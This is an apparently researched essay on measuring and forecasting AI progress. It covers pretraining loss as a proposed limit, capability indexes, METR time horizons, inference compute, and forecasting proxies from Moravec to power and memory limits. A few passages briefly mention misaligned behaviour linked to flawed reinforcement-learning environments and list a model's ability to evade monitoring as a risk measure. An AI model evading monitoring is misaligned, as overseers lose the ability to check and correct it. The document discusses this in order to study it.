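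Another objection is that recent models train on more code, so a test on code would make them look better than they are. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured open models' losses on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, which weakens the objection, though Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models.

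### Reinforcement learning and other objections to loss

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) lists them.

The most serious problem is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. In the table below, the losses and Anthropic's capability scores come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. The last column comes from Epoch AI.

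| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but o3 is about 10 points more capable. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. The two capability columns agree closely, so the gap doesn't come from Anthropic's scoring. Anthropic's own models differed less in capability, but Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet still scored 130, 133 and 140 with nearly the same loss.

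These numbers are consistent with the results of Du and colleagues, who compared models before any reinforcement learning. Models with equal loss have roughly equal ability at that stage, but developers have since learned to improve such models much more with further training.

Ivanov estimated how much capability scores rise without any improvement in loss. For 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, a linear formula using only loss and release date explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so 52% of the progress would have continued with no improvement in loss (interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, or whether it would hold if a limit on loss forced every developer to put its effort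 into later training.

Kaplan also objects that a developer under a limit could make its loss look worse with almost no effort, for example by changing the training setup, without making the model weaker. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text but may be as capable as any other. In the discussion under Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman also thought the measure easy to manipulate. Davidmanheim replied that most alternatives are easier to manipulate, except where a developer sabotages its result on purpose. These objections do not undermine OpenAI's existing record, because OpenAI had no limit to evade when it trained those models, but the measure could become less reliable once regulation depends on it.

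The third drawback is that limiting pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, developers could also use the time under a limit to find better training methods, then improve their models quickly once the limit ended. Kaplan would track loss together with a trained model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

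### Comparing loss between companies

Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, according to Davidmanheim, so its loss per token would be lower even if both companies' models predicted text equally well.

Suppose one company splits a 4,000-byte file into 1,000 tokens and its model has an average loss of 0.80 per token. Another company splits the same file into 1,300 tokens and its model has an average loss of 0.65 per token. The total losses are 800 and 845, so the second model is the worse predictor despite its lower loss per token. Dividing each total by the number of bytes gives losses per byte of 0.200 and 0.211, which can be compared fairly.

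OpenAI staff answered Davidmanheim's objection by pointing out that this adjustment is easy and that Pachocki had not proposed a specific rule. They are right about tokens, but each company also tests on its own private code, and no arithmetic can correct for one company's code being more repetitive than another's. According to oaoage, outsiders can therefore compare only the slopes of the two published curves. Even the slopes may not be fully comparable, since a given improvement in prediction may change the loss more on one text than on another.

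A shared test would need text that no company had trained on. Ivanov's approach of scoring recent text per byte works for open models because anyone can run them. For closed models, the companies would have to run the test themselves or give an outsider access.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The index reflects everything a developer does to a model, including reinforcement learning. Epoch AI fitted one line to the 10 models without reasoning training that set records from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the 13 reasoning models that set records from September 2024 to June 2026. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14.

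Epoch AI's data on record-setting models end in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. Extending the trend to November 12 gives 168, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2, released that week, scored 174, the top of that range, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra later roughly tied it. Two models are too few to establish a new trend, but they make it less safe to assume that the old one still holds.

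A line on this scale is partly a product of how Epoch AI built it. The model behind the index assumes one underlying ability, and the probability that a model with ability *θ* solves a question of difficulty *b* is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Equal steps in ability multiply the odds of success by equal factors. With *a* = 1, an increase of one unit takes the probability from 50% to 73%, and another takes it from 73% to 88%. Whether those are equal gains in any other sense, such as economic value, is a separate matter. Steady growth of 14 points a year could correspond to slowing, steady or accelerating growth in usefulness.

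The benchmarks also lean towards programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures, fitting each curve to earlier data and testing it on later data. The index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score all sped up when reasoning models appeared, to about two to three times the earlier rate. The fourth measure did not speed up. It was based on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend. Still, the three measures that sped up overlap so much in subject matter that they are weaker evidence than three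 independent measures would be.

### Time horizon

METR's time horizon depends on similar assumptions. METR fits an S-shaped curve relating a model's chance of success on a task to the logarithm of the time the task takes people. The horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. This works only if tasks get harder for models in a regular way as they take people longer.

The easy step from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks that Nguyen and Fithian found departs from that regularity. When they did not assume a straight-line relationship between task length and difficulty, difficulty for models hardly increased between tasks of about 2 minutes and about 30, and rose almost in a straight line elsewhere. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons before o3 reached 110 minutes in 2025 may be due to this flat stretch rather than to faster progress.

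*METR Time Horizons* describes a later METR update in which the time horizon of models from 2024 onwards doubled about every 3.5 months instead of every seven. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, up from 3.3-fold.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the times humans took on the tasks. METR had treated the average time of successful attempts as exact, even for tasks with few attempts, and had used an estimate where nobody succeeded. Every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of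 progress at a 3.5-month doubling time. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, because the human times for those tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

METR updated its results again on November 20, 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress remained exponential on some capabilities, but models did worse on work that needs judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of many hours on software tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do a day of research planning.

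### Why the capability measures did not break with the loss

According to Techkoll, METR finds no break in February 2026 in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own Capability Index. A jump in capability might be expected if OpenAI's models suddenly became much better predictors that month. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's index, which is a composite, alongside the newest time horizons.

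The industry-wide trend follows whichever model is best, which in June 2026 was Anthropic's, so it could hide a break in the trend at another company. But OpenAI's own scores show little sign of a break. From o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.2 that December, OpenAI's main models gained 6.3 points, or 9.5 a year. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, they gained 7.8 points, or 13.5 a year. The second rate is 1.4 times the first, but each score is uncertain by two or three points.

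Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a METR research note of December 5, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as long reasoning before an answer. A developer can improve that skill, and with it the benchmark scores, while the loss barely changes. OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between this skill and lower loss. Loss would then measure only one of two sources of progress, while both indexes, which let models use output tokens flexibly, would measure their combined effect.

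Invented numbers make the idea concrete. Let a model's score be

$$S = B + k \log_{10} m$$

where *B* is its score when it answers briefly, *m* is how many times more tokens it may use, and *k* is how many points it gains from each tenfold increase. With *m* = 100:

| End of year | *B* | *k* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 130 | 5 | 140 |
| 2025 | 132 | 11 | 154 |
| 2026 | 142 | 13 | 168 |

The score rises by 14 points each year. Better use of tokens accounts for 12 of those points in 2025 but only 4 in 2026. The brief-answer score, which should follow the loss more closely, grows five times as fast in 2026 as in 2025.

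The explanation is a hypothesis in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. One could test it by scoring the same models with a small, fixed number of output tokens. If METR is right, those scores should show a break in early 2026. If they don't, perhaps better prediction of OpenAI's code no longer improves benchmark scores much, or the benchmarks can't measure the newest models' gains.

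### Computation spent while answering

The same trained model can perform quite differently depending on how long it reasons before answering, how many attempts it makes, and whether it works for hours with tools. None of this changes its pretraining loss. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI states that reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

Repeated attempts are the easiest case to calculate. If each attempt at a problem succeeds 20% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

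$$1 - 0.8^n$$

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, ten independent attempts give it an 89% chance of solving it at least once, for ten times the inference compute. The user benefits only with a way to recognise the right answer, such as a program that runs the code or checks the proof. Without such a check, ten answers may be little better than one. Real attempts are also not independent, since a model that gets a problem wrong once will often make the same mistake again.

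Epoch AI scored OpenAI's Pro versions, which spend more computation on each answer, above the standard versions by 0.3 points for GPT-5, 1.8 for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. At a rate of 14 points a year, 3 points equal about two and a half months of progress. GPT-5.5 Instant, built for quick replies, scored 143.6 against 158.7 for the standard GPT-5.5, a difference of about 13 months of progress. Instant may differ from the standard model in its training as well as in how long it reasons, so inference compute may not account for the whole gap.

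A curve of performance against computation per answer describes a trained model better than a single score does. Predicting the training compute of next year's best model is not enough to predict its score, because the developer can still choose how much computation to spend on each answer. Published scores usually come from settings that allow a lot of computation, and ordinary users may get much less.

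Rising spending on inference could also make progress look more sustainable than it is. Suppose that every 3.5 months, the length of task a model can complete doubles and the cost of running the model on such a task triples. After a year, tasks would be about 11 times as long and cost about 43 times as much, so the cost per hour of human work replaced would have quadrupled. This growth would stop when the model became more expensive than the person. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that rising inference spending has not driven most recent gains. Comparing how fast inference costs and time horizons double on METR's tasks would test this claim.

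## How forecasters' proxies have changed since the 1970s

Since 1976, forecasters have used at least eight different proxies to predict AI progress, starting with the speed of a single computer. They dropped some because the forecasts failed, and others because a different input had become scarce. The distinction matters because forecasters can avoid admitting a mistake by switching to a new proxy.

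### Processing power matched to the brain

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec argued that AI was short of hardware, while many AI researchers at the time thought it was short of ideas. He estimated that human vision applies 10,000 simple operations a second to images of a million points. The PDP-10, a standard laboratory computer, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. A separate estimate, based on the number of neurons and how often they can fire, also gave a factor of roughly a million.

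Moravec then estimated when the gap would close. In 1976, a million dollars bought about a thousand small processors. He expected prices to fall 100-fold in five years and another 10-fold in the next five, so by 1986 the same money would buy the equivalent of a million processors, enough to match the brain.

The AI pioneer John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, was unconvinced. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a note filed under McCarthy's initials, expresses doubt that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times the processing power. It also suggests that existing computers might reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. The main objection to every later hardware forecast was the same, that the power a machine needs depends on what its programmers know.

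By 1986 nothing of the kind had happened. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explains that AI researchers' computers stayed at about a million operations a second until around 1990, because nobody paid for anything bigger. Moravec revised the forecast several times:

| When | Operations per second to match the brain | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 10^12 | A project on the scale of the Apollo programme | In about 10 years |
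| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Moravec (1998) based the last estimate, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, on the retina. He calculated that a computer would need to run a billion instructions a second to do the retina's work. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 10^14 instructions a second. As a check, Moravec pointed to Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion in 1997 with the equivalent of about a thirtieth of that computing power.

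Other researchers questioned both the number and the argument. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields where processing power was known to matter, and that progress elsewhere might depend on how much knowledge a program had. In the same exchange, Anders Sandberg estimated the brain at 10^16 instructions a second and asked how much algorithms matter. Moravec conceded that other shortages would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but still thought computing power determined the pace of progress at the time.

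The hardware arrived early. One H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, ten times Moravec's final figure, although it costs far more than $1,000. But Moravec had estimated only the computation needed to run a mind, not to train one. A machine with his 10^14 FLOP/s would take almost 190 years to train Chinchilla.

### Calculations per dollar

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the price of computing the main proxy. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that the brain performs 10^16 calculations a second and expected that much computing to cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037.

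Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test by conversing as convincingly as a person, and that the "singularity", a complete transformation of society, would follow around 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the 2045 date from the computation that $1,000 would buy and the world's total spending on computation. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations a second in the early 2030s. The world was already spending $100 billion a year on computation, which at that price would buy 10^25 calculations a second, a tenth of his figure for all human brains together.

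Kurzweil's later chart runs to 2023. In Bessemer Venture Partners' interview *AI escape velocity*, Kurzweil puts the best machine on it at 130 billion calculations a second per dollar. That is 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000, about one seventy-seventh of the earlier forecast. Kurzweil still calls the chart "my main graph", and the interviewer still gives 2029 and 2045 as Kurzweil's dates.

The 77-fold error in the price forecast did not delay AI by the several years prices would need to catch up, because developers bought thousands of expensive chips and used them together instead of waiting for a $1,000 machine. The amount a company would spend on one model turned out to matter much more than what an individual could afford.

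### The largest training runs

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) directly measured the compute, in FLOP, used in the largest training runs since 2012 and found that it had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. The paper claimed that compute had been driving progress and that the trend might well continue for a while, but it gave no date for human-level AI.

The trend could not continue for long, because most of the growth came from spending. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a later review, describes Ryan Carey's calculation that the trend would have to end 3.5 to 10 years after 2018 if no project spent more than 1% of US GDP. Epoch AI has measured only about fivefold growth a year since 2020, so the trend slowed near the early end of that range.

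The trend also included no threshold for human-level AI, so someone could extrapolate training compute to 2030 and still not know whether it would be enough.

### How biological anchors turns a requirement into a date

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when a single developer could afford to train "transformative AI". Cotra explained on AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that the term means AI that makes economic growth ten times as fast, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

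The method compares a supply with a requirement. The supply is the effective compute that a developer could afford for one training run in year *Y*:

$$A(Y) = S(Y) \times F(Y) \times G(Y)$$

*S* is spending in dollars, *F* is FLOP per dollar, and *G* is the gain from better algorithms since 2020. Cotra let each grow exponentially and then level off. Spending could reach 1% of the largest country's GDP. FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years, up to about a millionfold by 2100. The compute needed would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved.

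The requirement comes from several comparisons with biology, the anchors. One adds up the computation in all animal brains over the whole of evolution. Others assume a neural network about as powerful as a human brain and estimate how much training it would need, which depends on whether it learns from tasks that take seconds or years. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra spread 90% of the probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. The probability that the compute is affordable by year *Y* is then

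$$P(Y) = \sum_i w_i \times P(R_i \le A(Y))$$

where *R_i* is the requirement under anchor *i* and *w_i* is its weight.

A simplified example shows how a date comes out. Suppose the requirement is 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and the largest run in 2020 used 10^23. The supply has to grow by 12 orders of magnitude, that is, by a factor of 10^12. If it grows 3.6-fold a year, this takes

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} 3.6} \approx 21.6 \text{ years}$$

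and the date is about 2042. Cotra's full calculation gave later dates, partly because growth levels off. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Cotra posted the report as a draft and warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were "very much in flux". Others still relied on it, including Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who called it the most informative forecast available, with some caveats, in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040, partly because of a lower threshold. AI that could automate most AI research might be enough, because it would soon produce the other capabilities needed.

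### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argued that no such comparison could fix a date, because the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first of these, and an error in either of the others is enough to ruin the forecast.

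Yudkowsky's best-known example is energy. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky argued that they also use computation in different ways, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about those differences.

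Cotra's model included better algorithms, and Yudkowsky tested that part against history. Halving the compute requirement every two to three years implies a gain of about 50-fold between 2006 and 2021. Researchers with 2006 methods should then have been able to match any 2021 system by using 50 times the compute. Yudkowsky thought this was obviously false, since the methods of 2006 could barely train networks with many layers. New methods do more than reduce the compute needed for the same task, and a forecaster can't know beforehand what they will be.

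The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, which Gundlach and colleagues measured, partly supports this, because no fixed halving time could describe it. Mixture-of-experts models are another example. In 2021, Yudkowsky mentioned that the technique might change how AI uses computation but doubted that it would, and many leading models now use it.

Defenders of the method replied that Yudkowsky had misunderstood its purpose. If a developer can afford to build transformative AI by an expensive route in 2050, someone will probably have found that route or a cheaper one by then. The calculation therefore gives roughly the latest plausible date, and unknown new methods can only bring the real date forward. This is a good answer to the 20-watt comparison, but a latest plausible date is not a median. Cotra presented 2052 as a rough central estimate, arguing that other sources of error pushed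 the real date later.

The reply also depends on the expensive route working at all. Yudkowsky suspected that it would not, and that a much larger version of GPT-3 would soon stop improving. The evidence so far is against him. Developers have changed their methods, but the models of 2026 are recognisable descendants of GPT-3.

### What the retrospectives found

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) draws on John Crox's 2025 review, which compared the inputs to Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast with Epoch AI's later measurements. The forecast was close on spending and the price of computation. Its main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which multiplied the value of each FLOP by about 3.0 a year instead of the expected 1.3. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

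On a log scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of that error. Most of the rest came from longer training runs, which the model left out, and somewhat faster growth in spending. In the simplified example above, growth of 10.7-fold a year moves the date from 2042 to 2032. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress moves it to 2033.

Cotra based the mistaken estimate mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two to three years, reasoning that progress on a narrow benchmark would exaggerate progress towards general ability. For language models, the compute needed actually halved about every eight months. Cotra had acknowledged that this was the least researched part of the model, and the blogger nostalgebraist had complained at the time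 that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things".

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had made the more general criticism that the model gave too little probability to early dates because it treated the rates of progress as single values that never changed. The model put the chance of transformative AI arriving by the date that is now the median forecast at under 10%.

The retrospective partly supports both sides. Yudkowsky had correctly identified the quantity that would make the forecast wrong. But the error was in the value of an existing input, which a later reviewer could find and replace, and so far explaining it has not required a new kind of AI. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the resulting date was 2030.

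Astral Codex Ten counts the corrected model's date as a success for the method because it matches what people now expect. This match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because transformative AI has not arrived, so the date is untested, and the people who hold that expectation have seen the same trends.

### A requirement without biology

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, kept Cotra's projections of compute supply but used a scaling law instead of the brain to estimate how much compute would be needed. It defined the goal as a model whose scientific writing an expert could not easily tell from a human scientist's.

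The link is the removable part of the loss, *L* − *E*. An ideal judge who reads human text gains that many units of evidence per token, on average, that the model did not write it. Suppose the judge is satisfied at odds of ten to one, which takes ln 10, or 2.3 units. A real judge needs *s* times as much text as an ideal one. For the model to pass as human over *k* tokens, its loss must satisfy roughly

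$$L - E \le \frac{s \times \ln 10}{k}$$

Epoch AI used a median of 53 for *s* and an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for *k*. With *s* = 53 and *k* = 21,000, the middle of that interval on a logarithmic scale, *L* − *E* must be about 0.006, compared with 0.246 for Chinchilla. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, reaching 0.006 takes around 10^34 FLOP with 2022 methods. Epoch AI then lowered its estimates considerably, because a developer might find a way to automate science that takes less compute than imitating scientists' writing.

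The model's median date for transformative AI was 2029, with a 57% chance of arrival by 2030. Epoch AI described the model as an illustration of where trends lead rather than Epoch's overall view.

The weak point was *s*, which nobody had measured. Epoch AI polled its staff for estimates, which ranged from 10 at the 15th percentile to 290 at the 85th. Because loss falls so slowly with compute, that 30-fold range changes the estimated compute requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude. The Direct Approach removed the comparison with evolution and brains, but its answer depended on a guess that was just as hard to check.

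### Orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, did not estimate a compute requirement. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he compared GPT-2, which wrote like a young child, with GPT-4, which four years later wrote like a good secondary-school student. He estimated that physical compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. He expected another jump of the same size by 2027 and considered it strikingly plausible that this would produce AI able to do the work of an AI researcher.

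The growth rate agrees well with the 10.7-fold that Crox used. The step from effective compute to ability is weaker, because school ages are not a unit of measurement and equal jumps in compute need not bring equal gains in usefulness. Aschenbrenner also counted turning chatbots into agents as a third source of progress, but gave no comparable way to measure it.

Aschenbrenner's essay helped shift attention to electricity by describing the computing clusters that the trend would require: 1 GW around 2026, 10 GW around 2028 and 100 GW around 2030. The 1 GW cluster arrived on time. Whether anyone could build the next two had by then become a separate subject of study.

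### Four limits on training runs

In 2024 Epoch AI examined four possible limits on how large a training run could be by 2030 if developers were willing to pay for it.

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents, central estimate 100 million | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30, central estimate 9 × 10^29 |
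| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI's 2024 report "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, were likely to be feasible by 2030. Power would run short first, then chips. The report left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars needed.

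The power estimate starts from the training of Llama 3.1 405B, which needed about 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of 4, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic by a factor of 2, and longer runs by a factor of 3, for a combined factor of 24. The larger run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or roughly 6 GW.

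The largest known training run, Grok 4's, still used 400 times less compute than 2 × 10^29 FLOP. To reach that level by the end of 2030, the largest run would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year from now, which is the historical rate, so there is no room for a slowdown.

#### Power

Warnings that power will limit AI have grown stronger. In *The U.S. power grid is becoming AI's biggest bottleneck, Goldman warns*, Mills (2026) reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs expects data centres' power demand to rise 170% between 2025 and 2030. One of the bank's executives called power "probably the forever bottleneck". A new power plant or storage project in the US typically starts operating five years after applying for a grid connection. Since January 2026, developers have cancelled or significantly delayed 86 projects, 76 of them because of local opposition.

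The insurance broker Howden calculated that power to US data centres has grown 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown 2% a year (Arshad, 2026, *A 'mismatch in timing'*). Comparing these rates overstates the current strain on the grid, because data centres started small. They took about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so 19% growth adds less than one percentage point of the grid's capacity a year, while the grid adds two. At these rates, data centres would need all of the grid's new capacity by about 2030. The shortage would therefore become severe around the date of Epoch AI's forecast, though particular regions will reach it much sooner.

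Data centre builders can get around limits on grid power in several ways. Technology companies are building their own gas plants, and some states now require data centres to supply their own power. Companies are also considering paying directly for power lines and other grid equipment. A developer can spread a training run over several regions, or rent a finished site from a competitor, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

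These options cost more, but power is a fairly small part of the bill. Epoch AI expected that by 2030 the power infrastructure for a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips. Doubling the cost of that infrastructure would raise the combined bill by about 29%, which a company desperate for capacity would pay.

Delays are harder to avoid by spending more. Because of the long wait for gas turbines, on-site gas mainly helps companies that already hold orders or can find smaller generators. It also doesn't overcome opposition from neighbours. In November 2026 voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50% to 60% of projects to miss the one- to two-year schedules that developers are counting on.

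Limited power supply still causes delays, and companies that avoid the grid now pay extra, but it has not yet stopped the leading companies. The largest sites passed 1 GW in 2026, the low end of what Epoch AI expected for 2030. OpenAI's plans for 2027, taken as 12 GW, would exceed the 2024 study's estimate of 8 GW for what the best-supplied company could put into one training run by 2030, although OpenAI needs much of its capacity to serve users.

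#### Chips and memory

In 2024 the main bottlenecks in making AI chips were advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory in one unit, and producing high-bandwidth memory. Total output has grown quickly since then. If new capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers will have sold more than 300 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, so a training run using 100 million in 2030 looks possible. Manufacturers have postponed the limit on chip supply by building more factories, and they have to keep building them.

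Memory has since become the part in shortest supply. Factories make high-bandwidth memory and the ordinary memory in personal computers from the same supply of silicon wafers, so when manufacturers shift production to high-bandwidth memory for AI, ordinary memory becomes scarce. Alderson, a technology blogger, noted in early 2026 that the price of one common type had risen from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025.

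Alderson argues that memory caps AI infrastructure at about 15 GW until 2027. The cap presumably applies to additions, since AI-focused data centres already drew an average of about 18 GW in 2025. That makes it stricter than the IEA's estimate of 25 GW of new AI servers a year. The IEA's figure deserves more weight because Alderson's is one person's calculation, but both Alderson and the IEA describe a shortage that lasts through 2027. Alderson expects the shortage to ease in 2028, when new factories start producing in volume.

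Memory is a constraint today and has made every server more expensive, though the constraint will probably ease before 2030. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI had already identified high-bandwidth memory as a constraint but treated it as part of chip supply. A forecaster who tracked only the number of processors would have missed the memory constraint.

#### Data and latency

Developers have so far postponed the shortage of text, though it could return for kinds of work that no program can score.

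The latency limit comes from operations that must run one after another. In each training step, data must pass through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards, which takes some minimum time however many chips are available. Processing more tokens per step reduces the number of steps, but beyond a critical batch size the extra tokens add little. This limits how much useful computation a training run of a given length can do.

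No developer seems to have come near this limit. Its low end is 15 times the size of the training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 and 6,000 times the size of Grok 4's. But the estimate applies to pretraining. In reinforcement learning, more chips will not shorten an attempt that takes days, so waiting time could become a problem at a much smaller scale.

#### Finance

The 2024 study did not analyse investment in depth, but financing has since become a prominent worry. According to Mills, Goldman Sachs expects the largest cloud companies to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, over 60% more than in 2026. That would pay for about 35% of their capital spending, implying a total budget of $1.2 trillion. Those companies account for only 40% of AI-related borrowing, so firms with less income carry much of the risk.

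Borrowing has postponed this limit and made it more dangerous. When a site opens late, a company that buys chips out of profits can slow down, but one that has borrowed must keep paying interest while its chips sit without power. Grid delays can therefore leave borrowers short of money. A fall in lenders' confidence could cut growth in computing capacity faster than any physical limit, with little warning in the figures for chips or gigawatts.

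### Do new proxies protect old forecasts?

A sceptic can read this history as forecasters switching proxies each time one failed. Computers matched the brain's estimated computing power and human-level AI did not appear, so forecasters turned to training compute. Then GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute, and people began to track gigawatts and loss. Yudkowsky made the related complaint that someone in 2040 will be able to find a trend that events followed, but nobody can say today which trend it will be.

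Moravec's revisions fit the suspicion best. Between the 1970s and 1990s, his estimate of the brain's computing power rose 100-fold, and the machine in his forecast changed from a national project to a home computer. Each change had a reason, but together they moved the date by more than 40 years while his theory stayed the same. Kurzweil has the same fault even though he kept one proxy. He left his graph and dates unchanged when the price of computation missed its 2023 milestone by a wide margin.

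The defence of these changes is that the scarce input did change. In the 1980s AI researchers could not get fast computers. By 2020 the limit was how much a company would pay for a training run, and once companies were willing to pay billions, the limit became the supply of chips, electricity and memory. Prices and queues confirm this independently of any forecast. Memory, for example, nearly quadrupled in price. The switch to gigawatts was also a prediction rather than an excuse made afterwards, because Epoch AI named power as the next limit in 2024, before most of the delays that Goldman Sachs counted.

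That defence applies to chips, power and memory, which are inputs that can run short, but not to pretraining loss, which is a result of training. Interest in loss grew because training compute had become hard for outsiders to observe and no longer ranked the best models correctly. Forecasters who switched to loss for those reasons should count the switch as a failure of compute as a proxy.

A different weakness of gigawatt forecasts is that a prediction of 10 GW in 2028 can't be tested as a claim about AI progress unless the forecaster also states what 10 GW will achieve. Biological anchors was easier to test than most of its successors. Cotra published the requirement, the growth rates and the resulting probabilities, which is why Crox could find the faulty number five years later.

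The forecast dates are evidence against the harshest version of the suspicion, that forecasters want to avoid refutation. Yudkowsky cites Charles Platt's rule that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away, by which time nobody will check the forecast. Cotra's 2020 median fit the rule, at 32 years away. But the Direct Approach's 2023 median was 2029, only six years away, and Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast was 2027, only three years away.

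## How errors in the chain shift a forecast date

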